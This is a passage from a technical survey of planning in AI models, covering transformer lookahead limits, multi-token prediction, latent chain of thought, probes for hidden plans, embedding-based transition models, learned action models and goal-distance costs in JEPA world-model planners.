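So eight layers are enough for 33 steps, eleven times as many as the small transformer found. The comparison is only indicative, though, because the networks differ. In Ma and Sojoudi's construction, every token can use later tokens in the input, which a GPT-style model can't do. Its width also grows with the number of nodes in the graph, while Xu and colleagues fixed theirs at 128 numbers per token. The theorem also establishes only that suitable weights exist. Ma and Sojoudi prove that training finds the right weights in a much simpler case, a two-layer model whose first layer is fixed in advance and which learns from carefully arranged written searches.

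The small transformer reached six steps after learning from written traces. This is better evidence that training is the obstacle, because the network had the same layers, width and restriction on later tokens as the one that stopped at three. It still fell far short of 33, and it ran out of capacity when there were more branches. Training and network size both set limits, and the theorem alone doesn't show which one a particular model will hit first.

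### Training a model to predict several tokens at once

Standard training adjusts a model to predict the next token. Multi-token prediction adds further outputs, called heads, that predict the tokens after it. If x₁ … x_T is the text, the loss at position t changes from

−log p(x_{t+1} | x₁ … x_t)

to

−(1/n) Σ_{m=1…n} log p_m(x_{t+m} | x₁ … x_t)

where n is the number of tokens predicted and p_m is the probability given by head m. In use, only the first head writes, so the finished model works like any other.

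*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared next-token and multi-token prediction on star graphs with two branches and paths of five nodes, including the source. With next-token training, accuracy stayed at 50%, the same as guessing, however much data they added. Training the model to predict one extra token raised accuracy to 100% with half a million examples.

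Huang, Zhou and colleagues explain the improvement using the smallest possible case, a path from the source through one middle node to the target. The middle node is the difficult token to predict. The next token is the target, which already appears in the question, so the extra head can learn to predict it by looking back at the question. This teaches the first layer to attend to the target, and the second layer then only has to find the node that points to it. Next-token training sends a single mixed signal through both layers, and neither learns its part. They proved this for a simplified two-layer model and saw the same attention pattern in an ordinary eight-layer transformer.

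Multi-token prediction can also help when the Clever Hans cheat is unavailable. In a binary tree, every node on the path requires a choice, so looking up the next connection no longer works as a shortcut. Next-token training began to succeed there, but multi-token prediction still did better in most settings. On other puzzles, the gains from predicting seven tokens instead of one varied widely. Accuracy rose from 10% to 87% on 3-SAT, where the task is to find true or false values that satisfy a set of logical conditions, but only from 60% to 65% on Countdown, where the task is to find a calculation that reaches a target number.

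DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, uses a version of multi-token prediction, so the technique is practical. But a five-node path takes four steps by Xu and colleagues' count, only one more than their small transformer found. Frydenlund's related methods, which also train on future tokens, performed worse as the graphs grew. The evidence so far shows that a different training objective helps models learn short strategies, but not that it raises the limit to fifteen or twenty steps.

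*Thinking into the Future* (2026) trains a model to run its hidden states several steps forward before it commits to a visible token. This improved results on structured puzzles such as Sudoku compared with next-token training, but the training takes a lot of computation.

### Reasoning in continuous vectors

Running hidden states forward suggests a more general alternative, feeding vectors back into the model in place of written words. This is called continuous or latent chain of thought. The best-known method, Coconut, feeds back the hidden state from the last layer. Its training starts with written reasoning and replaces the written steps with vectors in stages. A simpler method, Soft Thinking, needs no training and feeds back an average of word embeddings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each word.

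The main argument for these methods is that a vector, unlike a written word, can hold several candidates at once. *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) proves that this can work for path-finding by constructing a two-layer transformer that decides which of two nodes can be reached from a source node. Each vector holds all the nodes reached so far, and the next vector adds those one step further. The answer is correct for any graph up to a given size, provided that the model takes more vector steps than the graph's diameter, which is the longest shortest path between any two nodes. The number of vector steps, rather than the number of layers, then limits how far the model can look ahead.

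The first results on real models looked good. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) repeated the Coconut experiments on ProsQA, a set of path-finding questions that use made-up words ("Every dax is a wug"). A small GPT-2 model answered 98% of the questions correctly when it reasoned in six vectors, 74% when it wrote out its reasoning, and 76% when it answered immediately.

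Coconut's vectors contributed little to its advantage over answering immediately. The Coconut model had learned from worked solutions, while the model that answered immediately had seen only the answers. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore trained single models that could answer either way, so that both ways benefited from the same data. On ProsQA, answering immediately was then exactly as accurate as using Coconut's vectors, and within half a percentage point of CODI, a related method.

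Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, reached the same conclusion by removing the vectors from trained Coconut models. In four models that had started as ordinary language models, accuracy on ProsQA fell by at most one percentage point. The final answer was already the strongest candidate at the first vector and remained so, so the models had computed it while reading the question. With Soft Thinking, the large model QwQ-32B processed the averaged embeddings almost exactly as it processed the single most likely word.

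By contrast, a two-layer model trained from scratch got 94.5% right with its vectors and 13.8% without them, and the vectors seemed to hold several possible next nodes at once. Making such small models wider helped much more than making them deeper. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that ordinary pretraining teaches a model to settle on one token in its last layers, which destroys the mixture of possible nodes. Continuous reasoning can therefore work as predicted, but an existing language model may not use it when it is added.

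Other tests on existing models mostly agree. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) found that slightly changing Coconut's vectors hardly affected the models. *The Weight of Silence* argues that in chess the benefit comes from the trained weights, not the vectors. In chemistry, *Reasoning or Just Prompting?* (2026) found that vectors computed for each question did little better than one set shared by all questions. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) partly explains this for image tasks. In the usual training data, the vectors carried little information about the answer, so the model learned to ignore them. It did use them when trained on data in which they were informative.

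The evidence in favour is strongest in arithmetic. On GSM8k-Aug, a set of school mathematics problems, the models in Dilgren and Wiegreffe's study needed their vectors. For 65% to 93% of the correct answers, the researchers could read the expected intermediate results from the vectors, which were mostly a lossy compression of the written steps. With the same training, written reasoning was 3.5 to 29 percentage points more accurate. Reasoning with vectors used about 9 to 13 tokens per answer instead of about 30.

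*Rethinking LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the average accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B on five benchmarks rose from 42.5% to 48.4% as the number of vectors increased to 256, then fell at 512. The comparison doesn't include the control from the chemistry study, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from reasoning about the particular question. Evaluators should replace a model's vectors with fixed ones and measure how much accuracy falls. If it hardly falls, the model is solving the task in a single pass, and the limits found with star graphs may apply to it.

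### Looking for plans in hidden states

Another way to measure hidden lookahead is to search inside the model for a plan, often with trained classifiers called probes. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that a successful probe is not enough to show planning. A probe could easily predict the later output of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6, even though that model plans nothing. They require a plan to both cause the later word and shape the words that lead up to it.

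Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an" for the right reason, the model must already represent "accountant". In Qwen-3 models, they found internal features that represented the coming word. Switching these features off made "an" less likely, and amplifying them corrected many of the mistakes. Larger models did better. The smallest always wrote "a", and only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably got "an" right.

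Longer plans were rare. When the models completed rhyming couplets, the larger ones chose a rhyme in advance, and changing the rhyme features often changed the final word. But the words leading up to it fit the new rhyme no better than those in the original line. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger model from Anthropic, did better in an earlier study by Lindsey and colleagues. A "rabbit" feature was active before the model wrote a line ending in that word, and the feature also influenced the rest of the line. Still, preparing a few words for a rhyme falls far short of planning a sequence of actions.

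Models that write out their reasoning also seem to look only a short way ahead while they write. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, probed hidden states throughout the written reasoning of two models, Qwen3-32B and a smaller model they had trained on the same twelve tasks. One task is to decide whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list. The probe's accuracy in predicting the answer stayed near chance until the model had counted the last digit, then rose above 90%. In a task about whether two nodes lie on the same loop, the probe could predict the answer only after the model had written out a complete path or loop.

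On easier questions, however, the probe could often roughly predict the answer from the first few words. Xu, Yu and colleagues used such signals to decide when Qwen3-32B could skip its written reasoning, and it skipped up to 16% of the time with almost no loss of accuracy. Skipping would not work for the counting and loop tasks, because both models did little better than chance when they had to answer directly.

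## Recording the state and predicting what an action changes

A planner can predict the effect of one action at a time and build plans from the predictions, instead of relying on hidden lookahead. This requires a record of the current state and a transition model. A language model can serve as the transition model, but it generates each next state token by token. In a test by Shlomi and colleagues, this took about 1.9 seconds per action, so a search that tried 10,000 actions one after another would take more than five hours.

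### Predicting the next state as an embedding

EmbedPlan, the system that Shlomi and colleagues built, does the prediction with embeddings instead of text. It works in four steps:

1. A frozen language model E turns the text of the state s and the text of the action a, such as "pick-up(C)", into two vectors.
2. Two small trained networks, π_s and π_a, shrink these vectors to 128 numbers each.
3. A third small network, T, predicts the vector of the next state.
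4. The system compares this prediction with the vectors of a list of candidate states and returns the closest one.

As a formula, the prediction is

ĥ = T(π_s(E(s)), π_a(E(a)))

and the answer is the candidate state c with the highest cosine similarity between ĥ and π_s(E(c)).

Only the small networks are trained, which takes about 15 minutes per domain once the embeddings exist. Training minimises L_state + 2 · L_action, and both losses have the same form as the loss for search encoders. L_state falls when the predicted next state is closer to the true next state than to the 127 other next states in the same training batch. L_action compares the predictions for up to 50 different actions applied to the same state, and it falls when the prediction for the true action is closest to the true next state. Without L_action, accuracy on unseen problems dropped from 54.6% to 35.3%.

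One prediction takes about 0.17 milliseconds if the state embeddings are already computed, and about 19 milliseconds if the system still has to encode the text.

### How far the predictions carry over

Shlomi and colleagues tested EmbedPlan on nearly three million transitions from nine planning domains, including Blocksworld, Ferry (a boat carries one car at a time) and Logistics (trucks and planes deliver packages). For each one, the system ranked 128 candidate states, and it scored a hit if the true next state was among its top five. Guessing would score 3.9%. The tests differ in how much the test data have in common with the training data. These are the results with Llama-3.3-70B as the frozen model:

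| Test transitions | Source of the 127 wrong candidates | True state in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Problems seen in training, other transitions | whole domain | 99.7% |
| Problems seen in training, unseen plans | steps of alternative plans | 51.2% |
| Unseen problems of the same domain | same problem | 54.6% |
| Unseen problems, one network for all nine domains | same problem | 37.2% |
| Unseen domain, trained on the eight others | unseen domain | 9.2% |
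| Unseen domain, trained on one other | unseen domain | 6.6% |

The 99.7% makes the task look easier than it is, because most of the wrong candidates in that test come from other problems. A method that always predicts "nothing changes" therefore gets 73.7% on the three domains where Shlomi and colleagues tried it. The 54.6% is uncertain because each domain had only one or two held-out problems, and choosing different ones shifted the score by about 11 points. Scores also varied widely by domain, from 26% in Depot, where hoists and trucks move stacked crates, to 76% in Goldminer, where a robot clears rock in a grid.

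On problems seen in training, EmbedPlan also did better than GPT-5.4 at choosing the true next state from the same 128 candidates. It ranked the true state first in 99.0% of Ferry cases and 96.3% of Logistics cases, while GPT-5.4 picked it in 44% and 92%. But EmbedPlan's small network had learned from other transitions of the same problems, and GPT-5.4 had seen none of them. On unseen Ferry problems, EmbedPlan ranked the true state first in only 12.0% of cases.

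EmbedPlan can return a state only if it is on the candidate list. When Shlomi and colleagues extended the list to all 46,205 Ferry states in their data, EmbedPlan still ranked the true state in its top five 86.9% of the time, but first only 35.2% of the time. The rules of a domain make it easy to generate the candidates, but they also give the exact next state. EmbedPlan therefore makes most sense where a team has a large log of states described in words and no rules.

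Errors can build up from step to step in a rollout. Shlomi and colleagues compared feeding back the raw predicted vector with "snapping", which first replaces it with the vector of the nearest real state. On Ferry, with 1,000 candidates, the system ranked the right state first at the second step 94.4% of the time with snapping and 52.4% without it. At the third step, the figures were 92.4% with snapping and 20.9% without. Raw predictions drift into parts of the space where no real state lies. Their cosine similarity to the nearest real state was 0.83 after one step and about 0.55 after that. Few of the test rollouts had more than two steps, so it is not yet known whether snapping also works over twenty.

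A system can score well on individual steps and still get few complete plans right. The system ranked the true state in its top five at every step for only 22.6% of unseen plans for familiar problems and 3.3% of plans for unseen problems, even though it received the correct state before each step.

### Why the network fails on new objects

Picking up block C changes only four of the facts in the description, and the rest of the text, including the problem and the goal, stays the same. That is partly why an action moves the embedding so little, less than reordering the facts does. Shlomi and colleagues did not test leaving the problem and goal out of the text, which a builder could easily try.

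On familiar problems the network can learn to use these tiny differences. New problems bring new objects, and 57.6% of the Ferry test transitions and 65.5% of the Logistics ones applied a familiar type of action to objects that had never appeared together in training. A person who has seen pick-up(A) and pick-up(B) can predict pick-up(C), because the rule is the same for any block. The embedding has no separate place for "the block that the hand picks up", so the network learns little from one block that it can apply to another. Its mistakes fit this explanation. In one Blocksworld case, the hand should have held B with C on the table, but the system returned a state in which the hand held C and B was on the table.

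Transfer between domains fails for a similar reason. Boarding a car onto a ferry works much like picking up a block, but the frozen models place each domain in its own cluster. Shlomi and colleagues add that L_action may worsen transfer by teaching distinctions that matter in only one domain. They did not test which cause matters more. The best transfer, 22.3%, was from Ferry to Logistics, which both involve transporting things.

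To find out whether the small network or the embedding was at fault, Shlomi and colleagues kept the network and changed its input. They did this for unseen problems in Ferry, Logistics and Goldminer:

| Input or method | True state in top five | True state first |
|---|---|---|
| Rule induction from the facts (no network) | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Counts of every run of 3 to 5 characters (character n-grams) | 79.4% | 41.9% |
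| Counts of words | 79.1% | 45.0% |
| List of which facts hold | 76.3% | 37.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B embedding | 56.8% | 21.4% |
| BGE-M3 embedding | 54.9% | 19.9% |
| Always predict "nothing changes" | 36.5% | 3.3% |

Character counts beat a model with 70 billion parameters, so the embedding is the main problem. But the test favours the explicit methods, because a program wrote every state from a fixed template. A given fact always appears in the same words, and an action changes only a few counts. In ordinary writing, "C is clear" might become "nothing is on C" or "you can lift C now", and character counts would not show that these are related. Rule induction would have no list of facts to start from. Shlomi and colleagues designed EmbedPlan for ordinary writing but have not tested it on any.

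The list of facts did no better than the character counts, even though it states the facts exactly. It has one position for each fact that occurred in training, so "holding D" has no position if block D is new. Rule induction solves this by finding which facts appeared and disappeared after pick-up(C) and replacing C with a variable. One example of each type of action is enough when an action always has the same effects. In Goldminer, 52 transitions contradicted the first example, because the effect of a laser or a bomb depends on what is in the cell. Rule induction scores zero on a new domain, because it has no rules for action types that did not occur in training.

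Better encoders improve accuracy on unseen problems, but not enough so far. Replacing a small text encoder with Llama-3.3-70B, which has roughly 640 times as many parameters, raised accuracy on unseen problems from 26.8% to 54.6%. Fine-tuning BGE-M3 raised its first-place accuracy on unseen problems from 3.8% to 9.3% when every state in the domain was a candidate.

### Writing the state as sentences, a dictionary or a matrix

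A builder can use a fact list when a simulator, database or game engine already stores the state. A missing fact can cause errors, because under the closed-world assumption a planner treats a door as unlocked if nobody recorded that it is locked.

If a language model chooses the actions, the builder also has to decide how to show it the state. In *State Design Matters* (2026), Wong, Plaat and colleagues compared several formats on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The same state can be written as a sentence ("Peg A has disks 2, 1, and 0"), a dictionary (`"A": [2,1,0], "B": [], "C": []`) or a matrix in which −1 marks an empty place. The score was the average share of the three disks that ended on the goal peg.

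| Model | Sentence | Dictionary | Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.3-70B | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Phi4-14B | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| LLaVA-7B | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Describing the state in sentences was the safest choice. The dictionary may have helped DeepSeek-R1-14B, but the gain could have been due to chance. Models that did well with the dictionary used its empty brackets to rule out moves from empty pegs, while LLaVA-7B kept trying to take disks from those pegs. Some models treated the −1 in the matrix as a disk.

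In another game, Messenger, the player must collect a message and deliver it while avoiding an enemy. The game refers to these characters by varying synonyms. Replacing the words with symbols lowered DeepSeek-R1-14B's score from 0.58 to 0.39, because the model could no longer identify which symbol stood for the enemy and which for the message.

These are open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so the results are probably weak evidence about frontier models. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the competition winners while working from PDDL, which is also a structured format. For a smaller model, a program can store the state as a dictionary and convert it to sentences for the prompt.

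Performance also depends on whether the model or the simulator keeps the record. In a separate set of Hanoi runs, DeepSeek-R1-14B scored 0.35 when its prompt contained the full history of moves, 0.49 when it wrote its own running summary, and 0.57 when the simulator supplied the exact current state. The model's summaries evidently lost or distorted some information. The smallest model, LLaVA-Phi3, scored zero even with the exact state, so a correct record doesn't help a model that can't act on it.

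### Learning the rules from recorded actions

An expert can write the action rules by hand for a classical planner to search with. Without an expert, a program can sometimes infer the rules from logs. The induction method in Shlomi and colleagues' table learns effects but not preconditions, and it needs a record of every fact before and after each action. Other methods can use less complete records.

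The SIFT algorithm needs only the sequence of actions, provided that each action names every object involved. Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner (2026), in *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information*, explain it with an agent that moves between grid cells, producing a log with entries such as move(c1, c2). SIFT proposes a hidden fact about each cell that becomes true when the cell is the second argument of a move and false when it is the first. The method assumes that no action makes a fact true when it is already true, so two arrivals at c2 without a departure in between would rule the proposal out. If the log contains no contradiction, SIFT keeps the fact, which in effect means "the agent is at this cell".

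Real logs often leave objects out, as when a robot's log records "unstack C" without naming the block underneath. SYNTH, the algorithm in *Learning Lifted Action Models From Traces of Incomplete Actions and States* (2025), can fill in the missing objects but has to observe the full state at every step. Gösgens and colleagues combine filling in missing objects with learning from actions alone. In Blocksworld, their algorithm gets only the actions "unstack x", "pick up x", "stack on y" and "drop", with no states. It first discovers the fact "holding", which shows which block each "stack on y" put down. From that it works out which block is on which, including which block was under C.

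Gösgens and colleagues prove that this algorithm recovers rules equivalent to the true ones if the log is rich enough, the world can always return to its starting state, and the hidden facts don't depend on each other in a circle. These conditions aren't necessary, and the algorithm also learned some domains where the world can't always return to its starting state. The algorithm needs accurate logs. The less the actions reveal, the more of the state someone has to observe. If the log of a sliding-tile puzzle records only "left" or "right", the algorithm also needs the position of the gap and the tiles around it.

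A robot with a camera receives images, not a list of facts. *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (Kikaj, De Smet and colleagues, 2026) presents NeSyAM, a method that learns from a sequence of images, the names of the actions and a full description of the final state. People still have to supply the types of fact, such as "clear" and "holding". For each pair of an action and a type of fact, the method chooses one of four roles: the fact is irrelevant, the action requires it and leaves it true, the action makes it true, or the action requires it and makes it false. For example, pick-up(A) makes "holding A" true, and it requires "A on the table" and makes that false.

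If the gripper is out of view after pick-up(A), the image taken then can't show whether the robot is holding A, but later images and the final state may make it clear. NeSyAM therefore follows whole sequences of possible states, while the earlier method ROSAME-I interprets each image separately and then checks neighbouring ones against each other. Across six simple domains, 90 of the 191 pairs had a role other than "irrelevant". With everything visible, NeSyAM got all 90 right and ROSAME-I got 87. When Kikaj and colleagues covered random parts of the images, NeSyAM still got 88 right on average, while ROSAME-I got only 61.

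NeSyAM was much worse at recognising irrelevant facts. Over all 191 pairs with everything visible, it got 118 right and ROSAME-I got 183. This is because an action's requirements can't be determined from a log of successful actions alone. If the light was on during every recorded pick-up, the light may be a requirement or a coincidence. ROSAME-I has a built-in preference that settles such cases, which NeSyAM lacks. A false requirement makes a planner reject plans that would work. Kikaj and colleagues suggest either preferring "irrelevant" when in doubt or collecting examples in which the doubtful fact is sometimes false.

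### World models that grow with experience

Another group of systems keeps the rules as text or code and revises them as the agent acts. *Schema* (2026) reviews several of these, including WorldCoder, which learns Python functions for what actions do, and PoE-World, which combines many small programs into one probabilistic model. In *Memento 3* (2026), a frozen language model writes a rulebook in ordinary language from its observations and turns it into code that makes predictions. *AGEL-Comp* (2026) adds new logical rules whenever something happens that the current rules did not predict. All of these systems need an environment where the agent can try actions.

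Rules about particular objects break when the objects change. MARS, a survival game, has versions in which cows attack and stone contains diamonds, so a rule about cows from the normal version is wrong. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RoleWorld*, write the rules about roles instead, such as "a source that yields a material". In a new world the rules stay fixed, and the agent only has to find out which object plays which role and with what values. It keeps several hypotheses and updates the probability of each one after every action:

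P_t(H) ∝ P_{t−1}(H) × L_t(H)

where L_t(H) is the probability that hypothesis H gave to what actually happened. If the rules predict wood and the agent gets coal, the kind of effect was right, so the system changes the value and keeps the role. If a cow attacks, the kind of effect is wrong, and the system may have to give the cow a different role. It accepts a revision only if the new version explains everything observed so far in the episode better than the old one. Xiao and colleagues report that this carried over well to worlds with very different object behaviour. It offers an explicit version of what EmbedPlan's vectors lack, a link between a new object and a known role, but it can't handle a kind of behaviour for which it has no role.

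*SCOPE* (Zhan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) deals with missing facts in simulated household tasks. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text (in this case GPT-4o), writes the initial state in PDDL and proposes a plan. A validator checks the plan against this description before the agent carries it out. If an action passes the check but fails in the house, the description is wrong. For example, a robot may not be able to see that it can't grab an object until it tries. SCOPE adds the new fact and keeps a record of which facts tend to be missing.

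In the simpler scenes of the VirtualHome simulator, Zhan and colleagues compared SCOPE with NESYC, which uses a classical planner. When only the agent's own actions changed the scene, NESYC succeeded in 90.1% of tasks and SCOPE in 88.2%. When new kinds of object behaviour appeared over time, NESYC fell to 56.3% while SCOPE stayed at 87.6%. This gap is much larger than the average gain of 11.3% that Zhan and colleagues give for all such tasks. Learning from failed attempts also requires that failures do no serious harm, which is true in a simulator but not always in a real kitchen.

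### One vector per object

When the only input is a camera image, an object-centred encoder can give each object its own vector, called a slot, and the transition model predicts how the slots change. This representation falls between a single embedding and a list of facts. *Slot-MPC* (2026) reports that slots need 99% fewer numbers to represent the state than a world model that keeps a vector for every patch of the image.

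The encoder has to separate the objects properly. In *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026) built world models on versions of one encoder saved at different stages of its training. When the robot had to push a T-shaped block into place, planning success correlated strongly with how well the slots separated the objects (0.96). In a second task, with cubes, the gains levelled off early. On the T-shaped block, the final version succeeded 84.7% of the time, and an older encoder that spread single objects over several slots succeeded 74.7% of the time. But the older encoder reached 85.3% when the model also received the robot's own position and trained on an extra prediction task, so extra inputs and training can make up for poor slots.

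The slot-based model also held up when objects looked different from those in training, but probably not because of the slots, since a model that used patches did nearly as well. Both built on similar pretrained image features, and a model that learned a single vector per image from scratch did far worse. All of them failed when the shape of an object changed, because a different shape moves differently when the robot pushes it.

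Comparing every pair of slots takes more work as objects are added, since ten objects make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. The survey *World Models* (2026) also points out that slots assume a scene made of separate things, which doesn't fit spilled water or a heap of sand. A slot is still a list of learned numbers. It may contain the information that nothing is on top of block C, but a planner that works with rules can't use it until another program turns it into the fact "C is clear".

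## Measuring how close a state is to the goal

The ideal measure of how close a state is to the goal is the number of actions in the shortest remaining plan. Computing it exactly usually means solving the problem, so planners use estimates. A bad estimate can lead a planner away from the goal even when the planner predicts the result of every action correctly.

### Counting goal facts

In the three-block problem, an obvious measure of distance to the goal is the number of goal facts (A on B, B on C) still missing. Stacking B on C first reduces this number from two to one. But it also leaves A under both other blocks, and the shortest remaining plan grows from six actions to eight.

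| State | Goal facts missing | Actions still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Start: C on A, B on the table | 2 | 6 |
| B stacked on C at once, A at the bottom | 1 | 8 |
| All three blocks on the table | 2 | 4 |
| B on C, A beside them on the table | 1 | 2 |

The best plan begins by unstacking C and putting it down, and neither action lowers the count. A planner that looks only two actions ahead and chooses by the count will stack B on C instead.

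### How a JEPA planner scores its plans

A robot that works from camera images has no goal facts to count. A planner built on a JEPA world model uses the distance to the embedding of a goal image instead. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, describe the procedure:

1. The encoder turns the current image and the goal image into embeddings z₁ and z_g, of 192 numbers each.
2. The planner draws many random action sequences from a Gaussian distribution.
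3. For each sequence, the world model predicts one embedding after another, up to a final embedding ẑ_H.
4. The planner scores each sequence by the squared Euclidean distance ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖².
5. It keeps the sequences with the lowest scores, fits a new Gaussian to them, and draws again. This loop is the cross-entropy method.
6. After a fixed number of rounds, the robot carries out the first part of the best plan, takes a new image and starts again.

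In a typical setting, the planner draws 300 sequences in each of 30 rounds and keeps the best 30 each time. Each sequence has five model steps, each covering five environment steps, so the planner looks 25 environment steps ahead and makes 45,000 predictions per decision.

LeWorldModel is trained to predict the next embedding and to keep the distribution of its embeddings close to a standard Gaussian, which prevents collapse. Neither objective involves the number of steps between two states, so nothing in the training makes the score in step 4 a good measure of how close a state is to the goal.

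### Latent distance in two rooms

Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, tested how well a planner's measure of closeness to the goal works in TwoRoom, a simulated world in which an agent moves between two rooms through a door. A planner using a reproduction of LeWorldModel reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. Prediction error does not explain the drop, because the planner plans at most 25 steps ahead, and even at 75 steps the predictor's error was 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moves.

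The problem was the latent distance, which had a correlation of 0.426 with the true distance over 7,140 pairs of positions. It rose with the true distance over short ranges, flattened near 80 units and fell slightly beyond about 120, so moving away from a distant goal could lower the planning cost. Consistent with this, 26 of the 37 failed runs ended farther from the goal than they had started.

The embedding did contain the position, since a linear model trained on 350 examples could predict it from the embedding almost perfectly (R² = 0.992). Singh therefore replaced only the cost function and left the world model and the search unchanged. One replacement was the distance between the decoded positions. The other came from a small network trained to predict how many steps apart two frames from the same recording were.

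| Goal cost | Correlation with straight-line distance | Cost across the wall ÷ cost within a room | Far goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared latent distance | 0.43 | 0.96 | 26% |
| Distance between decoded positions | 0.99 | 1.00 | 88% |
| Learned time to reach | 0.82 | 1.24 | 98% |

The learned cost predicted straight-line distance worse than the decoded positions did, but planning with it worked better because it accounted for the wall. Singh compared pairs of positions that were equally far apart, some in the same room and some on opposite sides of the wall. Only the learned cost was higher for pairs on opposite sides, where getting from one position to the other takes a detour through the door (third column).

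The result was weaker on the weights that Maes and colleagues released. Planning with latent distance reached 14% of far goals, compared with 70% for decoded position and only 34% for the learned cost. The learned cost was trained on embeddings of real images, but during planning it has to score predicted embeddings. Its error was 3% higher on predicted embeddings in the reproduction and 74% higher with the released weights, whose predictor was less accurate. Training on both kinds cut the 74% increase to 11%, and the 34% success rate was measured after this fix. Anyone training a goal cost should include predicted embeddings in the training data and compare the result with a simple linear readout.

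Singh's evidence comes from one environment, 50 test episodes per comparison and one training run per model. *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in three separately trained models. The directions of the embedding that encode position made up only 0.5% to 0.7% of the squared distance. Planning with these directions alone raised success from 1.7% to 90.8%, while using all the others left it at 1.7%. Searching more than three times as many sequences with the original distance measure raised success only to 2.5%.

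Li and colleagues also trained a cost function on the time between recorded states, which raised success on far goals from 7.0% to 96.7%. With a second world model, PLDM, success rose from 32.7% to 84.0%. Both gains were again in TwoRoom, and on a task with a robot arm and a cube, success rose only from 6.7% to 11.0%. The recordings also have to cover the important places. Planning with the learned cost function reached all of the goals when coverage was balanced, but none when few recordings passed through the doorway.

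### Why distant states all look equally far away

Yu and Ye (2026), in *Time-to-Goal*, give a general explanation of the flattening. Let X be the embedding of a state and Y the embedding of a state k steps later in the same recording, which serves as the goal. The average squared distance between them is

E‖X − Y‖² = B(k) − 2q(k)

B(k) collects the squared difference between the two averages and the variances of X and Y. The other term, q(k), is the sum of the covariances between matching positions in the two lists, so it measures how much the embeddings vary together. If the goal is Δ steps farther away, the average cost changes by

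[B(k+Δ) − B(k)] − 2[q(k+Δ) − q(k)]

This change is small when both B and q have stopped changing, so the planner gets almost the same cost for a state 80 steps from the goal as for one 100 steps away.

A simplified example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose each of the 192 numbers follows a standard Gaussian, the distribution LeWorldModel is trained toward. Then B is 384 for every k. Suppose also that the correlation between X and Y halves every ten steps. The average squared distance is then 192 after ten steps, 288 after twenty, 336 after thirty, 360 after forty and 372 after fifty. It grows by 96 over the second ten steps but only 12 over the last ten. The ceiling of 384 corresponds to a distance of 19.6, close to the plateau of about 20 in Singh's measurements.

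Yu and Ye found the same pattern in recorded runs of a four-legged robot in a maze (AntMaze) and an agent moving through four rooms (FourRoom). B hardly changed with distance, and q changed less and less as distance grew. At long range, comparing Euclidean costs identified the nearer of two states 53% of the time in AntMaze and 50% in FourRoom. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Their remedy is a small network f that maps embeddings into a new space, with a distance d(a, b) = α‖f(a) − f(b)‖, where α is a learned scale. It trains on three states from one recording, an anchor z_t, a state k steps later and another Δ steps after that, with the loss

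max(0, m + d(z_t, z_{t+k}) − d(z_t, z_{t+k+Δ}))

The loss is zero once the later state is at least m farther from the anchor than the earlier one. If m = 1, the earlier state is at distance 3 and the later one is at 3.4, the loss is 0.6. Training needs no rewards or positions, and the world model stays frozen. At long range, the new distance picked the nearer state 68% of the time in AntMaze and 62% in FourRoom.

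The planner can apply the new cost to every predicted state or only to the last one or two. The table compares both versions with the flat planner, which plans with a single world model and no higher levels.

| Task | Latent distance | Learned cost, every predicted state | Learned cost, last states only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 18.0% | 48.3% | 58.7% |
| FourRoom | 40.7% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Push-T (push a T-shaped block into place) | 40.0% | 42.0% | 51.3% |
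| Cube (move a cube with a robot arm) | 32.0% | 4.0% | 63.3% |
| Average | 32.7% | 43.9% | 63.0% |

The average of 63.0% is close to the 61.7% of a three-level hierarchical planner on the same tasks. On the cube task, scoring every predicted state worked very badly. The arm first has to approach the cube and prepare its grip, and Yu and Ye suggest that these necessary states still have a high cost, so the planner avoids them. The three-block problem has the same difficulty, since unstacking C brings no visible progress. Scoring only the end of the rollout lets the planner accept such states on the way. Part of the improvement on the cube may come from the shorter planning horizon, which Yu and Ye cut from four model steps to two for that task.

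### When a better ranking gives worse plans

A cost that orders states more accurately by time can still be worse for planning. *Progress-JEPA* (Bai and Xiong, 2026) trained a time-based cost on recordings of Push-T. Its rank correlation with the number of steps between two states was 0.91, compared with 0.79 for latent distance. But with the same trained model, planning with latent distance solved 86% of the tasks, while planning with the time-based cost solved 69%.

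Nearly all the failures of the time-based cost came after the robot touched the block, when it had to line the block up precisely. Latent distance seems to preserve the small differences in position that matter here. Switching from the time-based cost to latent distance near the block raised success only to 78%. Time-based training still helped by changing the embeddings. On the cube task, planning with latent distance succeeded 82% of the time with these embeddings and 68% with LeWorldModel's.

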